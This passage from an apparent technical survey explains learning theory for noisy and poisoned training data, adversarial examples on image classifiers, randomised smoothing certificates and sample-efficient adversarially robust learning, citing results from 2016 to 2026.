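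They also cite a 2023 result by Clément Canonne and colleagues on Gaussian mean testing, which means deciding whether a Gaussian distribution's mean is zero or at least some distance from zero. With suitable parameters, n examples are enough when an oblivious adversary adds outliers, but about n^(4/3) are needed when the adversary is adaptive. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a test that needs 1,000 examples against the oblivious adversary would need 10,000 against the adaptive one.

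On infinite domains, a finite increase in sample size may not be enough, however large it is. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) shows that a class of distributions can be learnable against an oblivious adversary who adds examples but not against an adaptive one. The theorem of Blanc and Valiant does not cover this case, because b is infinite when an added example can take infinitely many values. The theorem still applies to algorithms that read a finite number of bits from each example, because their domain is effectively finite.

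These gaps arise in testing, estimating or learning distributions. In classification, by contrast, ERM achieves an error of order η under both malicious and nasty noise for any class of finite VC dimension. An adversary that sees the sample therefore can't make such a class unlearnable, but it might still make efficient learning harder.

### From malicious to nasty noise

Blanc and colleagues ask whether an efficient algorithm for malicious noise can be turned into one for nasty noise. The nasty adversary has the advantages of seeing the whole sample and choosing which clean examples to replace. Subsampling deals with the first advantage, but whether the second matters depends on which input distributions the learner has to handle.

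Suppose an efficient learner achieves error ε under malicious noise at rate η for every input distribution. After subsampling, it only has to withstand an oblivious adversary who changes D to some D′ within distance η. This adversary removes a share η of D's probability and adds the same amount elsewhere. What remains of D is clean but has a different input distribution, which the learner can handle because its guarantee covers every input distribution. The added part acts as malicious noise.

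The learner therefore has error at most ε on what remains of D. In the worst case it misclassifies everything in the removed share, so its total error is at most

ε(1 − η) + η,

plus a small allowance for subsampling. At η = 5%, a learner that reaches the malicious floor of 5.26% has an error of 10% under nasty noise, which is the nasty floor for classifiers that give each input one label.

This equivalence extends several earlier results to nasty noise, including Kearns and Li's workaround of running a learner on many small samples until one is clean.

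Subsampling leaves a small probability of failure that falls only slowly as the sample grows. The usual way to reduce it is to train a classifier on each of several separate batches and choose the one that does best on held-out data. This can fail under nasty noise because the adversary sees all the batches and the held-out set before choosing its changes, so the classifiers may not be independent of one another or of the held-out set.

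Blanc and colleagues instead shuffle the sample, split it into groups and train one classifier on each. They classify each new input with one of these classifiers, picked at random. Shuffling makes the numbers of corrupted examples in the groups behave like independent draws. The adversary can still coordinate its changes across groups, but they prove that the average error has only a very small probability of being much larger than expected.

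### A class that separates the two kinds of noise

The argument above changes the input distribution, so it fails for a learner that works only on one known distribution. Blanc and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, the gap can then be arbitrarily large. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of cryptography relies on them. For any constant r, there is a class that an efficient algorithm can learn accurately from uniformly distributed inputs under malicious noise at some rate η. Under nasty noise at rate η/r, no efficient algorithm can learn the same class to even 51% accuracy.

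The proof hides a secret key in the training data. For example, 2% of the inputs might be on a "key side" and the other 98% on a "value side". A pseudorandom function labels the value side, and without its key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish those labels from coin tosses. The key side contains a codeword from which the learner can work out the key. This side is divided into many blocks of inputs, and all inputs in a block share a label, which gives one bit of the codeword. A learner that cannot recover the codeword has to guess on the value side, so it is right at most about 51% of the time, even if it labels the whole key side correctly.

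In the code, at most 1% of the bits in each codeword are −1, and a decoder can recover a short list containing the correct codeword when an adversary erases almost 8% of the bits. Blanc and colleagues obtain such a code by keeping only the codewords with few −1s from a random linear code.

A malicious adversary can erase bits but cannot flip them. Because inputs are uniform, the learner can estimate how many clean examples to expect in each block. The correct label always appears at least about that often. If the wrong label does too, the learner marks the bit as unknown. Erasing a bit therefore takes about as many added examples as the block has clean ones, and erasing 8% of the bits takes about 8% of 2%, or 0.16% of the sample. Below that rate, the learner decodes a short list of codewords and uses the value side to find the right one.

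A nasty adversary can relabel every −1 on the key side as +1. This changes at most 0.02% of the sample (1% of 2%) and makes every codeword look the same. The learner then gets no information about the key, even though the noise rate is only an eighth of what the learner could tolerate from a malicious adversary.

More generally, if at most a fraction p of the bits are −1, the code can withstand erasures up to almost H(p), the binary entropy. The ratio H(p)/p grows without limit as p falls, so the gap can be any constant. But the ratio grows only about as fast as log₂(1/p), so this construction produces a large gap only at very low noise rates.

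The separation is consistent with the subsampling theorem, which compares adaptive and oblivious adversaries that can make the same changes. Here the malicious adversary adds examples, while the nasty adversary replaces them. The nasty attack does not depend on seeing the sample, because an oblivious adversary who knows the target classifier could decide in advance to relabel every −1 on the key side. The learner succeeds even against a malicious adversary who sees the whole sample before choosing what to add. The separation therefore comes from the nasty adversary's power to choose which clean examples to change.

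It is also consistent with the equivalence for learners that handle every distribution. Such a learner must handle a distribution that gives no probability to the blocks labelled −1. Under that distribution, a malicious adversary could fill those blocks with examples labelled +1, and the learner would receive the same kind of data as under the nasty attack.

### Learners that ignore contradictory examples

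The learner in this construction treats contradictory labels as evidence of tampering, but many algorithms don't use that evidence. Blanc and colleagues study learners that ignore contradictory examples (ICE learners), which repeatedly delete pairs of examples with the same input but opposite labels until none remain, then train on the rest. Statistical-query learners that only estimate averages of g(x)y, for functions g of their choice, fit this description because the two examples in a contradictory pair cancel out.

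For ICE learners, the gap between the malicious and nasty noise rates that can be tolerated is at most a factor of two, even on one fixed distribution. If an efficient ICE learner tolerates malicious noise at rate η, then for any constant c < 1/2, there is an efficient learner that tolerates nasty noise at rate cη with almost the same error.

A malicious adversary can imitate a replacement with two additions. Suppose a nasty adversary replaces a clean example (x, +1) with a false one. A malicious adversary can add (x, −1), which makes the learner delete the clean example, and then add the false one. To do this, it must know which clean examples to cancel, including ones that come later. But subsampling protects the learner against a malicious adversary who sees everything.

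The factor of two cannot be improved if one-way functions exist. A malicious adversary can effectively flip a label for an ICE learner by adding two copies of the example with the wrong label, since one copy cancels the clean example and the other remains. A nasty adversary can do the same with one change. Blanc and colleagues use this difference to build classes that an efficient ICE learner can learn under malicious noise at rate η, but that no efficient algorithm can learn under nasty noise at rate cη, where c is a constant greater than one half.

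The class with the hidden codeword shows that ignoring contradictions can waste useful information. The paper that introduces it describes the class as artificial and leaves open whether any natural class has the same property.

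## Random and worst-case changes to the input

An adversary who cannot change the training data may still change a trained classifier's inputs. An adversarial example is an input altered by a small change that makes the classifier's answer wrong without changing the correct label. Image classifiers often withstand heavy random noise but fail on a much smaller change chosen by an adversary. In this section, D is the input dimension (the number of coordinates in an input), not the data distribution as before. The length of a change is its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates.

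### Error under noise and distance to the boundary

A linear classifier computes w·x + b and answers with the sign, so its decision boundary is a flat surface at right angles to w. Take a correctly classified input at distance r from the boundary, and add Gaussian noise, which means adding an independent normal number with mean zero and standard deviation σ to each coordinate. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary affects the answer. Gaussian noise looks the same in every direction, so that part is a single normal number with standard deviation σ, whatever D is. The classifier errs when it exceeds r. The error rate under noise is therefore

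μ = Φ(−r/σ), which gives r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below t.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give an example with σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error lies at distance 0.23. Each squared coordinate of the noise averages σ², so a typical noise vector has length σ√D, where D is the number of input dimensions. CIFAR-10, a standard set of colour photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels per image and three values per pixel, so D is 3,072 and the length is about 5.54. The classifier is correct for 99% of random changes of that length, but a change 24 times shorter can cause an error. In three dimensions, the same noise would have a typical length of 0.17, less than the distance to the boundary.

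The distance to the nearest error grows very slowly as the error rate under noise falls. For that distance to reach 1, which is still less than a fifth of the length of the noise, the error rate at σ = 0.1 would have to fall to Φ(−10), or about 8 in 10²⁴.

Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest error using projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly changes the input in the direction that most increases the network's loss. For most images, the measured distance to the nearest error was close to the prediction for a flat boundary. A network trained on adversarial examples deviated the most,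 and its errors were further away than predicted. The search may miss the nearest error, so the true distances could be shorter than those measured.

The formula failed for one network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The network had learned to resist small changes to every pixel, but under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 it classified only 78.2% of images correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues explain that its boundary is not nearly flat, as the formula assumes. Earlier work had found that the network seems to round pixels up or down at a threshold, which protects against small changes but not large ones.

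### Searching a random subspace

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) studies semi-random noise, which covers the cases between random noise and an adversary's free choice of direction. An m-dimensional subspace is chosen at random, and the adversary looks for the shortest change within it that alters the classifier's output.

For a flat boundary, the adversary's best move is along the part of w that lies in the subspace. Give w length 1, so that its squared coordinates sum to 1. A random subspace captures a share m/D of that sum on average, and the captured part has length about √(m/D). Each unit of movement brings the input only that much closer to the boundary, so crossing it takes a change of length about

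r√(D/m).

When m = D, the formula gives r, the worst case. When m = 1, the adversary has a single random direction and needs a change of about r√D, although the exact size varies a lot between directions. This variation shrinks quickly as m grows. For two classes and m of at least 250, the true size is between 0.89 and 1.14 times the formula's value with probability at least 90%.

An adversary with very little control over the noise can still find small changes that work, because the size of the change needed is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of dimensions the adversary can search. On an ImageNet photograph with 224 × 224 pixels, a random direction requires a change several hundred times larger than the worst case, but a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions requires one only ten times larger.

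For curved boundaries, Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature with balls that touch the boundary from one side without crossing it. At each point they take the largest such ball on each side and keep the smaller of the two. If q is the smallest radius this gives anywhere on the boundary, the curvature is κ = 1/q. Their theorem requires

κr ≤ (0.2/ζ) · (m/D),

where ζ is close to 1 once m reaches the hundreds. An adversary in the subspace moves the input a distance of about r√(D/m), mostly sideways. Over that distance, a boundary with curvature κ can bend away by about κr²D/(2m), and the condition keeps the bend below roughly a tenth of r. With 1% of the dimensions, q must be at least 500 times r. The condition applies separately to the boundary between each pair of classes, so it allows sharp corners where three classes meet. When it holds and m is at least 250, the formula is right to within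 a factor of about 0.8 to 1.6.

The formula was more accurate in experiments than this guarantee requires. Fawzi and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 images each, comparing the shortest changes they could find in random subspaces with the shortest they could find in the full space. When the subspace has a hundredth of the dimensions, the formula predicts that the changes in it will be 10 times as long. The average ratios were 10.4 for both ImageNet networks, 10.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 11.0 for one trained on CIFAR-10. The researchers did not measure κ directly, because it is hard to estimate in high dimension, but the boundaries looked nearly flat in two-dimensional slices, except at corners.

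Another experiment used a non-random subspace built from the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various positions and sizes. Adding a faint combination of these words, invisible in the altered photograph, made the network classify the photograph as a pineapple.

### Why random tests miss adversarial examples

The same geometry limits what a tester can learn by adding noise. Suppose a flat boundary lies at distance r and the tester draws changes uniformly from a ball of radius kr. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove that each draw crosses the boundary with probability at most

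½(1 − 1/k²)^(D/2).

For a CIFAR-10 image and changes up to ten times as long as the shortest successful one, this is about one in ten million.

In their experiments on ImageNet, they took images that an attack had fooled and drew 2,000 random changes for each, up to ten times as long as the attack's. At least one draw changed the answer for only 2.5% of these images with one network and 1.4% with another. On two-class problems made from CIFAR-10, the median was about 41%. If the boundary were flat, each draw would have about a one in ten million chance of changing the answer, so 2,000 draws would succeed on only about one image in 5,000. Either these boundaries curve considerably or the fairly simple attack had not found the nearest error. Ford and colleagues could learn more from noise because they increased it until errors became common. For a CIFAR-10 image and a flat boundary, noise must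 be about 24 times as long as the distance to the boundary to cause an error 1% of the time.

### Concentration of measure

A flat boundary may seem a convenient special case, but for Gaussian inputs it is the best a classifier can have. Suppose the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and the classifier errs on a region of probability μ. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that the probability of drawing an input within distance ε of that region is at least

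Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ).

Equality holds when the region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Any other region with the same probability is close to at least as many inputs. With μ = 1% and σ = 0.1, at least half of all inputs are within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99% are within 0.47.

Ford and colleagues apply this inequality to the noisy copies of one image, which do follow a Gaussian distribution. Any classifier that errs on 1% of the copies at σ = 0.1 has an error within 0.23 of at least half of them. The five networks they measured were close to this limit. The inequality does not cover the original image, because a clean image is not typical of its noisy copies.

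Many other high-dimensional distributions behave similarly. A distribution is concentrated if most of its probability lies close to every set that has probability at least one half. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, a 2018 paper, derives adversarial examples from this property in two steps. The paper assumes that the classifier errs on 1% of inputs and uses a distance b such that, for every set with probability at least one half, less than 1% of inputs lie further than b from the set.

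1. If at least half of all inputs were further than b from the error region, the error region would be further than b from that half. It would then have probability below 1%, which is a contradiction. So more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error.
2. Those inputs form a set of probability above one half, so all but 1% of inputs lie within b of them, and therefore within 2b of an error.

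This is useful to an adversary only if b is small compared with a typical input. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, calculate the distances for inputs made of D independent fair bits, where distance is the number of bits flipped. For any classifier with an error of 1%, about 1.17√D flips are enough to raise the error to 50%, and 2.34√D raise it to 99%. With 10,000 bits, these are 117 and 234 flips. The share of bits the adversary must flip tends to zero as D grows.

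### Do images satisfy the assumptions?

These theorems assume that the inputs are spread out over the space. Most of them also assume that the classifier makes some errors to begin with, since a perfect classifier has no error region. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, describe a theorem by Shafahi and colleagues that drops the second assumption. Let every coordinate lie between 0 and 1, and let U be the highest density that a class reaches anywhere, where the uniform distribution has density 1. If the classifier assigns that class to less than half of the cube, then an input from the class is misclassified or lies within ε of a different answer with probability at least

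1 − U·e^(−πε²)/(2πε).

At U = 10 and ε = 1, the bound is 93%. For comparison, opposite corners of the cube are 55 apart when D is 3,072. But the bound depends heavily on U. If a class fills only half the range of every coordinate, U is at least 2^3,072, and the bound guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 26.

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, published in 2023, proves that a robust classifier can exist only if some class puts most of its probability into a set of very small volume. Suppose all inputs lie in a D-dimensional ball of radius 1 and a classifier withstands every change of length up to 0.1. The inputs it protects must be at least 0.1 inside the region with their label. Shrinking any such region by 0.1 leaves at most 0.9^D of the ball's volume, or about 10⁻¹⁴⁰ at D = 3,072. No class can fit into so little volume if the data are spread evenly, but this is not implausible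 for photographs, which make up a minute fraction of all possible arrays of pixels. Robustness also requires the classes to lie far enough apart.

To measure how concentrated real images are, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, developed a method that searches for a region containing a given share of the images, with as few other images as possible close to it. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched among half-spaces and found regions with even fewer images nearby. They estimated that if an adversary may change every value in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8/255 of its full range, concentration alone would still allow a classifier to be right on more than 93% of images, up from an earlier estimate of 82%. Trained networks did much worse, so Prescott and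 colleagues conclude that concentration is not the main cause of their weakness. They did not build a classifier that reaches 93%, and nothing guarantees that a learner could find one. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, also from 2021, adds that the limit depends on the images' labels, which this calculation ignores.

In the most direct test of the effect of dimension, from June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues reduced high-resolution photographs to a series of smaller sizes, so that D varied while the content stayed the same. As resolution increased, the volume that each class occupied shrank exponentially, contrary to what most concentration theorems assume. Adversarial examples still became easier to construct, both for ordinary networks and for networks designed to resist them. Forcing one particular wrong answer took only slightly more distortion than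 causing any error, and the difference narrowed at higher resolutions. High dimension therefore seems to help the adversary, but the concentration theorems do not explain why. The study does not determine whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

### Randomised smoothing

The link between noise and distance can also protect a classifier. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, runs any classifier f on each copy and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how far an input can be moved in any direction with no change to this answer.

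Suppose there are two labels, A and B, and f assigns A to a noisy copy of x with probability p > 1/2. An adversary then shifts x by a vector of length t, so the noise is centred on the shifted point. The proof finds how far the probability of A can fall.

1. Nothing is known about f except that it answers B on a region of probability 1 − p under the original noise. The worst f is the one whose B region captures as much of the shifted noise as possible.
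2. That region should contain the points where the shifted noise is densest relative to the original noise. For Gaussian noise this ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of the change, and it increases with that distance. The worst region is therefore everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the change.
3. By the formula for flat boundaries, this boundary lies at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After the change it is t closer, and the probability of A is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − t/σ).
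4. This stays above 1/2 as long as t is less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

This is the same formula that gave the distance to a linear classifier's boundary, but here it does not require a flat boundary. It holds for any f because it describes the vote rather than f itself, so the vote can be robust at an input even when f makes an error very close by. With more than two labels, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p′)), where p′ is the probability of the second most likely label.

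In practice, p must be estimated. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues draws 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the most common label, then 100,000 new ones to compute a lower confidence limit for that label's probability. It abstains if the limit is 1/2 or less. Suppose σ = 0.25 and 99,000 of the 100,000 copies receive the label "cat". With 99.9% confidence, p is at least 0.989, so R is 0.25 × 2.29, or about 0.57. The adversary may know f, σ and the whole procedure, but must not know the noise before fixing the input, much as a learner had to keep its choice of subset secret until the adversary had corrupted the data.

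The method gives an upper limit on robust error, the probability that the classifier misclassifies at least one member of an input's perturbation set. This set contains the altered versions that the adversary may present, here everything within a given radius of the input. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the vote is correct and certified to at least that radius. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reported the following results on 500 ImageNet images, using the best of their noise levels for each radius.

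| Radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

A change of length 1 could alter a single colour value by the full range of 255 steps, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each. Certifying one image took 110 seconds.

### Limits of smoothing in high dimension

The √D gap makes defence harder, because the classifier must handle very large random changes to be protected against very small adversarial ones. At σ = 0.25, the noise on an ImageNet photograph has a length of about 97, but the certified radius in the example above was only 0.57. In one experiment by Ford and colleagues, a network trained and tested on CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.25 classified only 62% of them correctly, compared with about 95% for an ordinary network on clean images.

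The certified radius grows very slowly with the number of noisy copies. Even if the classifier gives every copy the same label, certifying a radius of 4σ with 99.9% confidence takes about 220,000 copies, and certifying 5σ takes about 24 million.

Many adversaries are limited in how much they can change each coordinate, not in the total length of the change. A change of ε in all D coordinates has length ε√D, so a certified radius R covers such changes only up to ε = R/√D. For an ImageNet photograph, a radius of 0.57 gives a limit of less than half of one step out of 255 per value. Protection against 8 steps would need a radius of 12, four times the largest in the table. Cohen and colleagues show that for any change longer than R, there is some f with the same probabilities under noise for which the original class would lose the vote. A larger guarantee would therefore need different noise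 or more information about f, not just a better proof.

Higher resolution does not by itself make matters worse, because averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 image gives a 56 × 56 image with a quarter of the noise in each value. As Cohen and colleagues point out, larger images can therefore tolerate a larger σ before their content disappears. If σ grows in proportion to √D, so does the radius, and the protection for each pixel stays the same. Extra coordinates cause difficulty when they carry new information that averaging would destroy.

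Smoothing can also prevent a class from ever being predicted. At σ = 0.25, nearly every noise vector added to a CIFAR-10 image has a length close to 13.9. If f gives some label only inside a ball of radius 10, almost all noisy copies of an input fall outside the ball, even when the input is at its centre, so the vote never returns that label. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, a 2025 paper, cites a finding that smoothing shrinks decision regions in this way and makes accuracy uneven between classes.

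One response is to smooth in fewer dimensions. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, a 2022 survey, describes reducing the dimension of the input before adding noise and using different amounts of noise in different directions. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, from 2024, splits the input into two lower-dimensional parts and smooths each.

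Some recent figures are much higher. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (April 2026) measures changes by the sum of their absolute values. At a radius of 3 on CIFAR-10, it reports a certified accuracy of 81.0%, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison, and nearly ten times faster certification. But it passes the noise through a linear approximation of the network near each input, so its certificates are only as reliable as that approximation, whereas the guarantee of Cohen and colleagues makes no assumption about the network.

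Smoothing has also been applied outside images. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, from July 2026, uses it in a system that detects attacks in network traffic. Measured robustness exceeded certified accuracy in every comparison, by up to 30 percentage points. The paper interprets this gap as a sign that its certificates, based on 200 noisy copies, are conservative. However, the attacks used to measure robustness were designed against a different model. Attacks designed against the smoothed classifier itself might do more damage, so part of the gap may be due to weak attacks.

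## Learning to withstand worst-case inputs

Randomised smoothing protects an already trained classifier. A learner can instead aim for robustness during training by fitting both the clean training inputs and every altered version of them. Until recently, the best general guarantees required far more data than ordinary learning does. Two papers from August and September 2026 closed that gap, although the learners they describe need a lot of computation.

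### Robust error and adversarial training

If U(x) is the perturbation set of an input x, the robust error of a classifier h is

R_U(h) = P(h(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x)).

Robust error equals the ordinary true error if U(x) contains only x. The definition assumes that altered versions keep the original label. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) describes U as a way for the user to encode that belief. If the belief is false, robust error can be misleading. Suppose inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the correct label changes at 0.5, and U allows shifts of up to 0.05. A classifier that labels every input correctly then has a robust error of 10%, because shifts can move a tenth of the inputs across 0.5.

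Robust ERM chooses the classifier from a given class for which the fewest training examples have a misclassified version. Nobody can check every version of every image, so adversarial training approximates robust ERM for neural networks. At each step, an attack such as projected gradient descent searches for a high-loss version of each training image, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss on that version.

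For thresholds on a line, robust ERM is no harder than ordinary ERM. Suppose a classifier predicts label 1 when x < a, and inputs can shift by up to r. Whatever a is, the worst shift moves an input x to x + r if its label is 1 and to x − r if its label is 0, so the learner can shift the data once and run ordinary ERM. The problem becomes harder when the worst shift depends on the classifier.

### Why fitting the worst case can fail

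The usual proofs of generalisation count the patterns of mistakes that a class can make on a sample. In ordinary learning, there are exactly as many patterns of mistakes as patterns of labels, so the VC dimension limits both. With a perturbation set, a mistake anywhere in U(x) counts as a mistake on x, and the number of patterns of mistakes can be much larger.

*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) shows this with m inputs that all have label +1 and whose perturbation sets do not overlap. Each of the 2^m subsets of these inputs has its own classifier, which labels every point +1 except for one point in the perturbation set of each input in the subset. No two classifiers share any of these error points. The class has VC dimension at most 1, because two error points of the same classifier always get the same label, and error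 points of different classifiers never both get −1. But each subset's classifier makes robust mistakes on exactly the inputs in that subset, so the VC dimension of the robust mistakes is at least m, and m can be arbitrarily large.

For a similar class, every proper learner (one that must return a member of the class) fails. The class contains only the classifiers with error points near exactly m of 3m given inputs. The data distribution is uniform over the 2m inputs on which the target classifier makes no robust errors, and the learner receives m examples. Any classifier it returns has error points near m inputs. The learner can avoid the inputs it has seen, but it can't tell which of the others the data distribution includes. Averaged over the possible targets, the distribution includes at least half of the m faulty inputs, so the robust error is at least 25%, even though the ordinary error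 is zero.

Montasser and colleagues prove that for each sample size m, there is a class where any proper learner given m examples has robust error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7 for some target. They then combine these classes into a single class of VC dimension 1. A proper learner for this class fails on some distribution however many examples it uses, even though a member of the class has zero robust error on that distribution.

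In the basic construction, a learner that can return a predictor outside the class can simply take a majority vote of any three different classifiers in the class. No two classifiers share an error point, so the vote is +1 everywhere.

### Learning by bagging

In the same paper, Montasser and colleagues proved that for every class of finite VC dimension d and every choice of perturbation sets, a vote among some members of the class achieves low robust error. But their bound on the sample size grew as d·d\*, up to logarithmic factors, where d\* is the dual VC dimension. This is the size of the largest set of classifiers in the class whose answers take every possible combination as the input varies. It can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1. At d = 10 that is 2,047, so the bound could be about 2,000 times the ordinary one.

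*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) removed the factor of d\* with a much simpler learner. The learner uses bagging, a method Leo Breiman introduced in 1996 that trains classifiers on random resamples of the data and combines their predictions by vote. With n training examples, it works as follows.

1. Pick a random number t between n/4 and n − 1.
2. Draw t examples, with replacement, from the first t examples.
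3. Run robust ERM on the drawn examples.
4. Repeat these steps on the order of d\* + log(1/δ) times, and return the majority vote.

If some member of the class has zero robust error, the vote has a robust error of order (d + log(1/δ))/n, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The main idea of the proof is that different robust ERM classifiers tend to fail at different points. A single classifier may make an error somewhere in a large share of the perturbation sets, but the vote fails only if at least half of the classifiers are wrong at the same point.

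To bound how often that happens, Montasser picks the version of each input that the largest share of robust ERM classifiers would get wrong, counting over all possible training samples. This choice depends on the data distribution but not on any particular sample. Once the versions are fixed, this is an ordinary learning problem with VC dimension at most d, and robust ERM fits its training data perfectly at the chosen versions. Ordinary learning theory then implies that, for most inputs, only a small share of the classifiers get even the worst version wrong.

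The learner has only one sample, so the proof applies the same reasoning to resamples of it. A resample omits any given example with probability at least 1/e, or about 37%. If a vote among the classifiers trained without an example gets one of that example's versions wrong, then at least half of those classifiers, and so at least 18% of all the classifiers, are wrong on that version. Few examples can have a version that so many classifiers get wrong, so the vote is rarely wrong on an example it has not seen.

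### Voting over random halves of the data

Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently reached the same rate with a different proof. Their learner, binomial bagging, runs robust ERM on every subset of the training data and takes a majority vote. This is equivalent to tossing a fair coin to decide whether to keep each example, then averaging over the tosses.

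Suppose again that some member of the class makes no robust errors on the sample. We leave out each example in turn and train the vote on the rest. Let q be the number of omitted examples that have at least one version the vote misclassifies, and for each of these, fix one misclassified version.

1. For each of the q examples, at least half of the classifiers trained without it are wrong at its fixed version. Half of all subsets omit the example, so at least a quarter of all subsets give a classifier that is wrong there. This is possible only if at least 1/16 of all subsets give classifiers that are wrong on at least q/5 of the fixed versions.
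2. A classifier trained on an example is right on all of its versions. A subset whose classifier is wrong at r particular versions must therefore omit all r of those examples, and only a share 2^(−r) of subsets do so.
3. By Sauer's lemma, the class can make at most (eq/d)^d different patterns of mistakes on the fixed versions, once q is at least d. The patterns with at least q/5 mistakes therefore account for at most a share (eq/d)^d · 2^(−q/5) of the subsets. For large q this is less than 1/16, which contradicts the first step.

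Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that q is at most 60d. For example, if d = 1 and q = 60, there are at most 61 patterns, and each pattern with at least 12 mistakes comes from at most one subset in 4,096. Together, these patterns cover at most 1.5% of subsets, but the first step requires 6.25%.

The learner is as likely to err on a new example as on an omitted one, so the expected robust error is at most about 60d/n. With d = 10, about 60,000 examples are enough to bring it down to 1%, whatever the perturbation sets are. To make the guarantee hold with high probability, the learner trains a separate vote on the first t examples for each t from n/4 to n − 1, then takes a majority of these votes.

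If no member of the class has zero robust error, a simple majority vote is too crude. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead average the vote shares over different values of t and use held-out data to choose the share required to predict label 1. Their method uses on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, the same as in ordinary agnostic learning. Montasser's bound for this setting has extra logarithmic factors.

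Neither rate can be improved for every perturbation set, because ordinary learning is the special case in which U(x) contains only x. But some perturbation sets can make learning easier. Ashtiani and colleagues point out that if U(x) is the entire input space, even a class of infinite VC dimension is robustly learnable. Only a constant classifier can then have any robust accuracy, so the learner only has to choose between two classifiers.

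### The computing cost

Both learners run robust ERM many times. Montasser proves that the dependence on d\* is unavoidable for learners that can access the class only through robust ERM. For every d, there are classes with d\* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which any learner that runs robust ERM fewer than d\* times can have robust error above 20% with probability at least 1/3, however many examples it has.

In that construction, for any smaller collection of classifiers, there are two inputs with opposite correct labels to which no classifier in the collection gives different labels. The learner therefore can't tell which input has which label, however it combines the classifiers. In ordinary learning, by contrast, a majority vote of three ERM classifiers is enough for the optimal rate. The requirement is still mild for some familiar classes, such as halfspaces, for which Montasser notes that d\* equals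 d.

The exact version of binomial bagging would need 2^n runs. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that on the order of d\* + log(n/δ) random subsets are enough for each value of t when some member of the class has zero robust error. With 60,000 examples there are 45,000 values of t, so the total number of runs is still very large. The runs don't depend on one another, though, so they can be done in parallel, whereas the 2019 boosting method had to train its classifiers in sequence.

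Each run may itself be infeasible. Both proofs require a classifier that is right on every version of every training example, if the class contains such a classifier. Adversarial training of a neural network does not guarantee this, because the attack may miss the worst version and training may end with poor weights.

### A Gaussian example with a large gap

The 2026 results appear to conflict with *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), which describes a distribution that takes one example to learn in the ordinary sense and many more to learn robustly. Each label y is +1 or −1, and the input is yθ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of D coordinates, where θ is unknown to the learner. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) considers the case where θ has length √D and σ is at most a constant times D^(1/4).

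Suppose D = 10,000, every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1, and σ = 5. From one example (x, y), the learner can estimate θ as yx and classify a new input by the sign of its dot product with this estimate. The noise in each coordinate is five times as large as the signal, but it mostly averages out over 10,000 coordinates. The dot product times the correct label has a mean of 10,000 and a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier errs on fewer than one input in 10,000.

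An adversary who can change every coordinate by up to 0.5 can push each one against the sign of the estimate, which lowers the dot product by half the sum of the estimate's absolute values. That sum is about 40,700, most of it due to noise, so the dot product falls by more than 20,000 and nearly every answer becomes wrong.

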